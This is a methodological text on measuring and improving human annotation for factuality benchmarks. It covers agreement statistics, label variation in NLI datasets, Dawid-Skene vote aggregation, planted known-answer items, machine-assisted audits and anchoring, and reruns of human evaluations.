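- the complete table of label pairs, from which readers can calculate other coefficients
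- raw agreement, and agreement on each label
- the exact name of the coefficient, with any weights or distances and the reason for choosing them
- a confidence interval, and whether it keeps related items together
- how many labels are missing, and why

For the skewed example, most of this fits in a short paragraph below the table:

Two annotators independently labelled 100 claims, each from a different answer, and skipped none. They agreed on 90. Each marked 7 claims as unsupported, but they had only 2 of these in common, so agreement was 0.95 for "supported" and 0.29 for "unsupported". Cohen's kappa, the measure planned before labelling began, was 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.56).

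## Error or ambiguity: reading disagreement and combining votes

The two annotators in the skewed example disagreed on 10 of their 100 claims, and each of those claims still needs a label. If one annotator misread the evidence, the other's label should stand. But careful annotators may also disagree because more than one label is defensible, which researchers call label variation. Choosing a single label would then hide a real difference between readers. We can't tell from the votes alone which has happened.

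### Whether more votes settle a split

If disagreement came only from carelessness, extra votes should cluster around one answer. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets and had 50 people use a slider to rate how likely each pair's hypothesis was, given its premise. Removing unreliable raters and unusable ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

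Ratings that scatter around one true answer should form a single peak, while ratings from two camps of readers should form two. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a curve with one peak and a curve that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs, the extra peaks made no difference. Where they did, the curve with several peaks usually predicted better, so the camps were not due to chance in who had rated the pair. However, the researchers deliberately kept the instructions brief, and fuller ones might have led some of the camps to agree.

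Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had picked the majority label. In the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These two examples, slightly shortened, had the same split among the first five annotators:

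| Premise | Hypothesis | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute attached | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

With more votes, annotators nearly agreed on the first pair but remained split on the second. Five votes are too few to tell such pairs apart. If 60% of people would choose entailment and 40% neutral, a group of five will produce a neutral majority about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a group of 100.

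Even 100 votes don't always produce a stable majority. When a separate group of 100 people labelled 200 pairs from SNLI and 200 from MultiNLI, their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MultiNLI pairs.

A split that persists can still be due to error. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task on which people disagreed although usually only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. If 40 of 100 people wrongly believe that the Empire State Building was the first building to surpass the Eiffel Tower in height, another 100 people would probably split in much the same way.

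### Asking annotators to stand by their reasons

Errors are easier to identify when annotators explain their labels. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 of the MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. Annotators could choose more than one label for a pair, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

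In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Reason, paraphrased | Accepted later by its author? | Accepted by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | It is $5 for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 |
| Neutral | The premise says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes | 3 |
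| Neutral | The premise doesn't give a maximum price | Yes | 3 |
| Contradiction | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 |

Only the neutral label remained. The annotator who had chosen contradiction seems to have mistaken the lowest price for the usual one, and noticed this on a second reading. Two colleagues had accepted the faulty reason, so a rule based on their votes would have kept the contradiction label.

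The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 pairs, counting each label once per pair however many people chose it. They later judged 129 of these (14.7%) to be their own errors. If a label needed a reason that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, 236 (26.9%) would fail. After the annotators had rejected their own errors, an average of 1.5 labels per pair remained, so mistakes explained only part of the disagreement.

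These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary text, because earlier annotators had disagreed on every pair. The method can also count a correct label as an error if the annotator gave a poor reason for it, or accept a misreading if the annotator repeats it. Even so, a team that can't run a second round for every claim could run one for the disputed claims.

The four annotators also differed in how readily they accepted a reason. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the second-round verdicts varied with the judge, the sentence pair and the writer of the reason. On their scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between pairs and only 0.13 between writers. They conclude that the data fit several valid interpretations better than one shared truth.

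This conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which comes from only four judges. A strict judge may understand a sentence the same way a lenient one does but demand more support for the label, and a clearer instruction might remove that difference. Chew and colleagues also caution that stable patterns between annotators can come from shared shortcuts or unequal expertise.

### The text, the guidelines or the annotator

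*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examined 510 disputed or potentially disputed MultiNLI pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The categories fall into three groups: uncertain meaning in the text, gaps in the guidelines and annotators' habits. The table gives one example from each group, with paraphrased premises and votes from ChaosNLI.

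| Source of disagreement | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Someone calls a thing absurd, and Sir James nods | Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| Guidelines | Nur Jahan, Jahangir's wife, built this for her father, who served as Mughal prime minister | Her husband Jahangir served as Mughal prime minister | 24 / 45 / 31 |
| Annotators | 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty | 58% of its beds are empty, said the report | 97 / 3 / 0 |

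A nod usually means agreement, so Sir James probably thinks it's absurd, but the text doesn't say so. People who accept likely inferences will choose entailment, and stricter readers will choose neutral.

For the second pair, the choice between neutral and contradiction depends on whether both sentences refer to the same prime minister. The guidelines could specify whether annotators should assume that they do. The 24 votes for entailment are harder to defend, because the prime minister in the premise is the father. Disagreement on a single pair can therefore come from both a gap in the guidelines and annotator mistakes.

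The third example is the most worrying for anyone checking faithfulness. The premise doesn't mention a report, yet 97 people accepted the addition. A model that invents a source this way adds unsupported information, but the output would pass a majority vote almost unanimously.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that disagreement over ambiguous text reflects genuine variation, whereas clearer instructions can usually fix disagreement over the guidelines. They regard choosing entailment merely because the sentences share many words as a likely error, but accepting a small addition as legitimate variation. Treating small additions this way is reasonable for everyday inference, but accepting one is also an error under a faithfulness rule that requires support for every detail.

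The groups also overlap. The disagreement in the Sir James example comes from the text, but an instruction to accept only what the premise states would settle it. The useful question for a protocol designer is whether a rule can settle a disagreement without defeating the purpose of the labels.

### Different labels for similar reasons

Annotators' explanations can show whether they understood the text differently or only applied the labels differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the explanations in VariErr and another inference dataset, LiveNLI, into eight kinds of reasoning. In one example, two annotators both justified their labels by saying that the premise didn't mention something, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. They needed a clearer rule about missing information, which a third vote would not have provided.

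For each pair, the researchers compared how four annotators split on the label with how similar their kinds of reasoning were, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Split on the label | Similarity of reasoning, VariErr | Similarity of reasoning, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three to one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two to two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In LiveNLI, annotators who split evenly on the label reasoned almost as similarly as those who agreed on it. But the categories of reasoning are broad. Two people may both write that something "isn't mentioned" while thinking of different details, so a reviewer still has to read the explanations.

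Some of the disagreement depends on who is annotating. In VariErr, the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% to nearly 60% across the four annotators. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise which of the four had written a label and its explanation. It was right about 57% of the time from one example and 96% from the average of 50, compared with 25% by chance. The program may have partly recognised writing style, so the result shows that the annotators had stable habits, but not that they understood the sentences differently.

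In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested one clue that software might use to find ambiguous items before anyone labels them. The clue was the presence of words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which change what a reader can infer. For example, "some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals do.

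In ChaosNLI, hypotheses containing negations attracted slightly more disagreement, but the difference was sensitive to errors in the program that detected them. Sentence structure explained only a few percent of the variation between items and could not identify the most disputed ones. The effect might be larger in ordinary data, because nearly every ChaosNLI item comes from a pool on which annotators had already disagreed. The program also ignored some relevant features, such as negative prefixes. For now, searching for negations cannot replace collecting several labels per item and examining the reasons for disagreement.

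### Five ways to combine votes

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label wins | Fails when most annotators make the same mistake |
| Extra votes on split items | More people label an item until one label has a clear lead | Never re-examines items on which the first annotators agreed |
| Adjudication | Another person reads the evidence and the reasons, then decides | Can turn one person's interpretation into the official label |
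| Dawid-Skene | A statistical model gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be accurate | Treats a well-founded minority view as inaccuracy |
| Full distribution | The researcher keeps the share of votes for each label | Needs many votes, and includes mistakes along with defensible labels |

Majority vote works well when annotators are usually right and their mistakes are unrelated. Collecting extra votes only for the items that need them makes better use of a limited budget. Adjudication suits disputes that evidence can settle, especially if the adjudicator also records whether the disagreement came from a mistake, a missing rule or an ambiguous text.

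The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates the true labels and the annotators' accuracy together:

1. Start with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. Use them to estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator confuses one label with another.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every item, giving reliable annotators more influence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

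Suppose annotator A marks a claim as unsupported, while B and C mark it as supported. From their other labels, the model estimates that A is right 95% of the time and that B and C are each right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing these three votes is:

| If the claim is really | A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | All three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
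| Unsupported | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.152 |

If half of all claims are supported, the probability that this one is unsupported is

0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018) ≈ 0.89

The majority label is "supported", but the weighted vote strongly favours "unsupported".

The result also depends on how common each label is. If 90% of claims are supported, the two products become 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.0162 for "supported" and 0.1 × 0.152 = 0.0152 for "unsupported". "Supported" then wins narrowly, with a probability of 52%. When annotators check an accurate model's output, even a very good annotator's lone objection may not be enough to label a claim "unsupported", and sending the claim to an adjudicator is safer than trusting either vote.

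Dawid-Skene estimates annotators' accuracy from their agreement, without known correct labels. If B and C repeatedly make the same mistake, it can overestimate their accuracy and underestimate A's, even though A is right. It also assumes that every item has one correct label, so in the example about Sir James, it would make whichever group of readers was smaller look less competent.

### How TRIVIA+ used up to six labels

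Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues combined several of these methods for TRIVIA+, their benchmark of answers to questions about supplied articles. In the first round, which covered a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did. Before the second round, the researchers used Dawid-Skene to identify and remove several low-performing annotators. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each sentence in the rest of the data. A majority vote decided each sentence's label.

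Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. The first round collected no more votes when the first two annotators agreed, so roughly one in nine of those labels may be wrong. The annotators probably tended to misjudge the same difficult sentences, because if their mistakes had been independent, two who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time with two possible labels, and more often with four.

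The second round avoided this weakness by collecting three votes on every sentence. If there are two possible labels and each annotator is right 77% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time. The chance of labelling every sentence in a three-sentence answer correctly would rise from 46% to 65%. Removing low-performing annotators should have raised accuracy further, but any mistakes that annotators shared would have reduced the gain.

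Removing annotators with low scores is simpler than weighting every vote, and it is the right response to someone who clicks at random. But an annotator may also score low by consistently rejecting a debatable rule, such as the one that treats an unstated share price as a contradiction, and may have found a fault in the guidelines. Reading a sample of each low scorer's disputed labels before removing anyone would distinguish the two cases.

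Errors that remain after the vote can change how good a detector appears to be. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced 15% of the final labels with labels from dissenting annotators. The measured F1 score of a language-model judge fell from 0.694 to 0.651, although its answers were the same.

### Which items need one label

Factual questions with a settled answer need one label. If 60 of 100 annotators say the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and 40 say 1899, the split reflects what the annotators know or how carefully they looked. A fact-checking model that copied the split and gave 1899 a 40% chance would be less accurate. People who use the labels may also need a definite verdict, for example to decide whether to correct a published claim.

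Keeping disagreement is most justified when the text or the question can reasonably be read in more than one way. SNLI and MultiNLI give no final label to pairs without a majority, and researchers usually drop these pairs from training and testing. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, object that this removes pairs that give readers strong reasons for both entailment and contradiction. These differ from pairs that are neutral because readers find no strong reason for either. A benchmark without the conflicting pairs can't test how a model handles ambiguity.

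Putting every disputed item under a single "disagreement" label isn't a good solution either. Nighojkar and colleagues trained five language models on four different sets of labels, and the models did worst with the set that included a "disagreement" label. Their experiment measured how easily models could learn the labels, which is only indirect evidence of whether the labels are valid. A more obvious flaw is that the label mixes careless mistakes with genuine ambiguity and doesn't record which answers annotators were split between.

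A full distribution of votes preserves information about disagreement if there are enough votes. When three of five people choose a label, the share of the population who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Nie and colleagues paid up to five cents a label for short sentences, which makes 100 votes per sentence affordable. Annotation for the Japanese fact-checking benchmark cost about $2.50 per annotator per claim, so 100 votes on one claim would cost about $250. For claims that take research, a few labels with the annotators' reasons are a better use of the money.

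The choice therefore depends on the item:

| Kind of item | Example | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence can settle it | The year a tower opened | One label, with adjudication if votes conflict |
| The guidelines don't cover it | Whether adding "said the report" is an error | One label, after writing a rule and relabelling similar items |
| The text has more than one reasonable meaning | A claim about "he" when two men fit | Each defensible label, with the interpretation behind it |
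| The question asks for an opinion | Whether an answer was useful to its reader | The full distribution, from many of the intended users |

The third kind needs care because restoring the context may remove the ambiguity. If an earlier sentence shows who "he" is, the annotators should see it and choose one label. If the full answer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, a benchmark can accept any defensible label as correct, provided it reports results on these items separately. Otherwise a system's score could rise just because the test contained more items with more than one acceptable label.

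## Testing the labels: hidden items, second passes and machine suggestions

Every way of combining votes depends on at least one annotator noticing a problem. Suppose two people independently label 100 claims. Sixty are true, 35 contain an obvious error, and 5 contain an error that four out of five readers overlook. If the annotators make no mistakes on the other 95, they will agree on about 98 claims, with a kappa of about 0.97. But they will both miss about three of the five subtle errors, and an adjudicator will never see those three because the annotators agreed on them.

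Agreement can even rise because annotators don't know the topic well enough. In the pilot for DeepFact, their benchmark of long reports by AI research agents, Huang and colleagues noticed that second annotators whose expertise didn't quite match the topic often deferred to the main annotator or settled for the same superficial judgement. To find errors that annotators share, researchers need to compare the labels with something other than the annotators' votes.

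### Hidden claims with known answers

A known-answer item is one whose correct label the researchers establish beforehand. They hide it among the ordinary items to check whether annotators label it correctly. Huang and colleagues hid 143 such claims among the 621 in their test set.

The annotators were PhD students who checked reports on research questions they had written themselves. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area of their questions. AI systems produced six reports for each student, who chose the three they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five annotators.

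To make unsupported items, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes they had seen AI systems make:

| Type of mistake | Original sentence, shortened | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Guo's study reports one finding and Forsberg's another | The two names change places |
| Analysing them | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 cells |
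| Generalising | Persistence is among the factors linked to better listening scores | Persistence is the primary factor |

Confirming that a change made a sentence wrong takes much less expertise than checking a claim from scratch. For supported items, the researchers picked sentences that made one narrow claim and cited a source for it. A language model and then a person confirmed that the source supported the claim. When the experts later saw how the items had been made, they accepted 99.3% of the intended answers.

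Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden items correctly, although they knew that the batch contained tests and that full pay depended on passing them. An annotator who marked every item "unsupported" would have done better. That answer would score 80% at the ratio the researchers aimed for, one supported item to every four unsupported ones, and 84% on the final set, where 120 of the 143 items were unsupported.

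Such an annotator would be useless on the ordinary claims, most of which were supported. But the comparison shows that a single accuracy figure summarizes an unbalanced set poorly. The experts got 87 items right. If these included all 23 supported items, the experts caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. If they included none, the experts caught 87, or 73%. Reporting accuracy separately for supported items and planted errors would show how many errors the experts caught, and using equal numbers of each would cut the score of an annotator who always gives the same answer to 50%.

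Hidden items also test only for the kinds of mistakes their designers thought to plant. An expert who concentrates on the science might miss two swapped citations but be good at spotting a misleading conclusion. The 60.8% figure is strong evidence that these experts missed many errors of the planted kinds, but weaker evidence about their accuracy on the rest of a report.

### How much of the improvement was human judgement

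Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An expert labels the claims alone.
2. A machine checker labels them too, and gives its evidence wherever it disagrees.
3. The expert compares the two explanations and keeps or changes the label.
4. The researchers update the benchmark and score the machine against the new labels.

The experts did this with three machines, each stronger than the last, and their accuracy on the hidden items rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The paper describes four rounds because it includes the unaided one. The experts were not more accurate than the constant answer until the second audit.

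An expert who copied a better machine would also improve. A breakdown that matches the first audit makes it possible to separate copying from judgement. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Machine right (104 items) | Machine wrong (39 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right before the audit | 64 | 23 |
| Expert right after the audit | 96 | 19 |

The experts went from 87 correct answers to 115. Copying the machine every time would have given them 104, so deference alone could account for 17 of the 28 extra correct answers, and the other 11 came from judgement. The experts and the machine had disagreed on 63 items, and the experts ended up right on 51 of them. This breakdown doesn't cover the later audits, where the machines were better and copying them would have helped more.

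The expert and machine labels were both wrong on 16 items, and the audit corrected none of them. Experts reviewed a label only when it differed from the machine's, so the audit missed any mistake they shared with the machine, just as comparing two annotators' labels misses any mistake they share.

Some of the gain may not depend on human judgement. When machines audited one another, the result beat the audited machine's own score in every pairing, so comparing two sets of evidence seems to help whether a person or a machine does it. Some of the gain may also come just from checking a claim twice. The audits took about a third of the experts' total time, and the study had no comparison group that spent the same time rechecking claims without a machine.

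The fourth step creates a further problem, because the machine has influenced the labels that the researchers use to score it. The first machine was right on 73% of the hidden items. If each item is either supported or unsupported, its measured accuracy would have been too low (56%) against the experts' unaided labels and too high (81%) against their labels after the audit.

This affects the paper's main comparison, in which the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark and the best system that had played no part in the audits scored 69.1%. The lead may well be real, but a fair test would use labels that neither system had influenced. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the benchmark whenever later updates change more than 5% of its verdicts.

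### A second pass over finished labels

In a second pass, people recheck labels that an earlier project treated as final. Peisakhovsky and colleagues did this in September 2025 with 500 summaries labelled consistent. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, had people check those candidates, and found errors in 128 of the summaries.

They couldn't decide about another 88 of the 500 and dropped them. One of these was a summary saying that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the space station, when the source said only that "the time came for his departure". Of the remaining 412 summaries, 31% had the wrong label. Two reviewers judged GPT-4o's suggestions for 150 examples, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.73. Both saw the same suggestions, so this figure doesn't cover errors that GPT-4o failed to list.

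This search was for missed errors, so it couldn't show how often the original annotators had been too strict. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for mistakes in both directions. They took 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each statement came with a document and a human label of "attributable" (supported) or "not attributable". Four language models judged every statement, and at least one disagreed with the human label on about 40% of them. Three automatic judges then discarded the disputes in which the model's reasoning was incomplete, incoherent or unjustified, which left 344.

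Two authors reviewed each of these and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable:

| Verdict on the disputed label | Number | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The case was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Most of the corrections changed "not attributable" to "attributable", so the annotators had usually erred by being too strict, whereas the mistake in the summaries was being too lenient. A team that rechecks only the items labeled "attributable" may therefore conclude that its annotators are too lenient and miss the cases where they are too strict.

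Some of the ambiguous cases reflected true label variation, but others came from gaps that a rule could close, such as whether a source that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000. The reviewers also found the work hard. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases, and they rechecked 171 of them for slips.

### How corrected labels changed the rankings

Seo and colleagues compared fact-checking models before and after correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases. These were the five best on the original labels, scored by macro-F1 out of 100:

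| Model | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

All of these models are now old. Every model's score rose, but the general-purpose models' scores rose more, so MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth.

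Part of this could come from how the researchers chose labels to review. They reviewed a label only if one of four general-purpose language models disputed it, so every correction moved the benchmark towards a judgement one of those models had already made. They left those four out of the ranking to avoid favouring them. But o1 and the other general-purpose models in the ranking probably make many of the same judgements, while MiniCheck may have correctly disagreed with labels that none of the four disputed. The corrected labels are very likely better than the originals, but the new ranking is less certain.

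The reviewers also read the model's reasoning before deciding, and a fluent argument may have swayed them. Huang and colleagues hid more from reviewers when they checked disputed labels in other datasets. For ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, experts relabelled 30 disputed sentences without seeing the old label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict. They agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28, but they could use search engines and other language models, which might tend to give the same verdicts.

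The result was different for SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels. The researchers found that the evidence for 12 of the 29 labels didn't justify them. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported, but the abstract reported only that no link had been found for common variants of the gene. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's explanation with the machine's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the dataset's in six cases and the machine's in four, and couldn't decide in seven. Disagreement between a label and a machine's verdict is a good reason to recheck the label, but not to change it.

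### Errors the machine doesn't flag

The choice of automatic checker determines which labels get a second look. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared checkers that judge whether a document supports a claim. The best two had almost the same average accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%, but often flagged different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either checker were flagged by both. The checkers also often missed small errors in sentences that otherwise copied the source closely. On summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the document.

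Using several machines reduces this problem, but they may still miss the same errors. Having people recheck a random sample of the labels that no machine flagged is safer. Suppose a machine flags 200 of 1,000 labels, and reviewers find that 60 of those are wrong. Counting only those errors gives an error rate of 6%. If reviewers then check 100 of the other 800 and find 5 wrong, the best estimate is that about 40 of the 800 are wrong, which brings the rate to 10%. Because the sample is small, the true number among the 800 could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 90.

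Mixing the two groups also reduces bias, because a reviewer who knows that a machine has disputed every label on the list will expect to find mistakes.

### Showing assessors the machine's label

Machines can also make suggestions while people are labelling for the first time. In the 2024 TREC track on answers with citations, Thakur and colleagues compared the assessors' support labels with GPT-4o's under two conditions:

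| | Assessor worked from scratch | Assessor saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Sentence-passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa, calculated from the label totals | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" from the assessor | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

The two conditions covered different topics, so the suggestions may not explain all of the increase. GPT-4o gave a similar mix of labels in both, which suggests that the two sets of passages weren't drastically different, but one set could still have been much easier to judge.

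If the suggestions did cause the increase in agreement, there are two possible explanations. The machine's label may have helped assessors by prompting them to reread a passage. It may also have anchored them, pulling their judgement towards the machine's whether or not the machine was right.

Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. That assessor might have reread the passage after seeing the machine's label of "full support". Assessors also occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere.

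GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes missed the end of a long sentence, or labeled a passage as partial support when it was only on a similar theme. An assessor anchored to GPT-4o's labels would have copied these mistakes.

Assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels still rejected some of them. In 6.3% of pairs, GPT-4o's label was "fully supported" and the assessor's was "unsupported", slightly more than the 5.9% when assessors didn't see its label. The disagreements that became rarer mostly involved partial support. This is consistent with the labels being helpful, because assessors still rejected what looked like plain mistakes, but also with anchoring, because people are easiest to sway when they have no firm view.

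### What the 537 reassessed pairs can show

To find out who was right when people and GPT-4o disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 pairs from scratch. The table compares this person's labels with the earlier ones:

| Original condition | Same label as GPT-4o | Kappa | Same label as the first assessor | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 0.29 | 31% | −0.03 |
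| Saw GPT-4o's label | 52% | 0.27 | 37% | 0.07 |

The kappas are low partly because the researchers chose only pairs on which GPT-4o and the first assessor had disagreed, so the new assessor could match at most one of the two on any pair. If the new assessor had agreed with each equally often, both kappas would have been close to zero, however well the three agreed on ordinary pairs. The figures therefore don't measure the reliability of the TREC labels as a whole.

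The new assessor sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor, which is evidence that many of the original human labels were wrong or at least debatable. This evidence is not conclusive, because the new assessor was one person with their own labeling habits. They chose full support for half of the pairs, while the first assessors had chosen no support for 47% of them and GPT-4o had chosen partial support for about half.

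Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B label the pairs. It agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch pairs and 0.46 on the others, but its kappas with the first assessors were negative. Language models evidently use these labels in similar ways, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

The reassessment can't reveal anchoring, because it left out every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, including any where the assessor accepted a wrong suggestion. Someone who saw no labels could have judged a random sample of the agreements from each condition. This would have shown whether agreed labels were wrong more often when assessors had seen the suggestion.

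### An experiment to separate help from anchoring

In DeepFact's first audit, the experts' accuracy rose from 62% to 92% where the machine was right and fell from 59% to 49% where it was wrong. Help greatly outweighed harm, but the fall came from only four changed answers, too few to estimate the effect of wrong suggestions. The experts had also answered before they saw the machine's verdict, which came with its evidence, and the researchers had warned them that both they and the machines made mistakes. TREC's assessors saw only GPT-4o's label, and saw it while they were still deciding, so anchoring may have been stronger there.

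An experiment could measure both effects on the same material. Before it starts, a careful group would establish the correct label for each pair without seeing any machine output. The researchers would then randomly assign assessors to four conditions for each pair:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | Ordinary accuracy |
| No suggestion, with a second look later | The benefit of extra time |
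| Suggestion shown from the start | Help and anchoring together |
| Own label first, then the suggestion and a chance to revise | Whether committing to an answer reduces anchoring |

Some of the machine's suggestions should be deliberately wrong. Machines tend to make mistakes on difficult pairs, where people also do badly, so planting wrong suggestions on easy pairs would show whether assessors abandon answers they would otherwise have got right. The researchers would tell assessors beforehand that some suggestions are false, and exclude the affected labels from the final dataset.

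The analysis has to treat right and wrong suggestions separately. It should measure how much right suggestions raise assessors' accuracy, compared with no suggestion, and how much wrong ones lower it, which is the anchoring effect. Because most suggestions are right, an overall average could hide serious anchoring. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65% would take roughly 330 judgements with wrong suggestions and 330 with no suggestion, or more if mistakes cluster by assessor or topic.

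Anchoring matters most when a team will use the labels to test the machine that made the suggestions, or one like it, because any mistakes that annotators copied would then count as correct. For most other purposes, a team might accept some anchoring in return for more accurate labels overall.

### When another team repeats the study

Repeating a whole evaluation with new people tests more than any check within one team. ReproHum, a British-funded project, asked laboratories to rerun published human evaluations of generated text. Each rerun covered one quality on one dataset, and the original researchers supplied details of their methods. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) combines three years of results.

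One rerun tested factual correctness directly. The original study, from 2022, had two people check scientific definitions written by three systems and say whether each contained any errors. They could search the internet. *ReproHum #0033-05* (2025) describes how two new raters repeated the task. The table gives the percentage of definitions with errors:

| System | Both raters found an error: original | Rerun | At least one did: original | Rerun |
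|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 38 | 78 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 52 | 78 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 86 | 78 |

The original study found large differences between the systems, and the rerun found almost none, yet the two pairs of raters were about equally consistent. Subtracting one percentage from the other shows that the raters in a pair disagreed on 19% to 22% of definitions in the original and 21% to 27% in the rerun. A reader could not have told from either study's agreement that another pair might reach a different result. Perhaps the raters counted different things as errors, because a question about "any errors" doesn't specify whether an imprecise phrase is one.

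Belz and colleagues also gave the task to two language models, which ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. The researchers suggest that this makes the original result more likely to be correct. This agreement is a reasonable tie-breaker, but the models may share a standard that people would reject.

A single rerun can mislead as easily as a single study. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an evaluation in which three people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points. Their results supported the original, but a second laboratory's did not, ranking the human-written explanations last instead of first. The next table adds other reruns and shows how many pairs of systems kept their original order, which about half would do by chance.

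| Quality judged | Evaluators per study | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a definition contains errors | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Coverage of an explanation | 3 | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of a meeting summary | 4 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Preservation of meaning, on a 0–100 slider | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Preservation of meaning, choosing the closer of two texts | 120 in each rerun | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |

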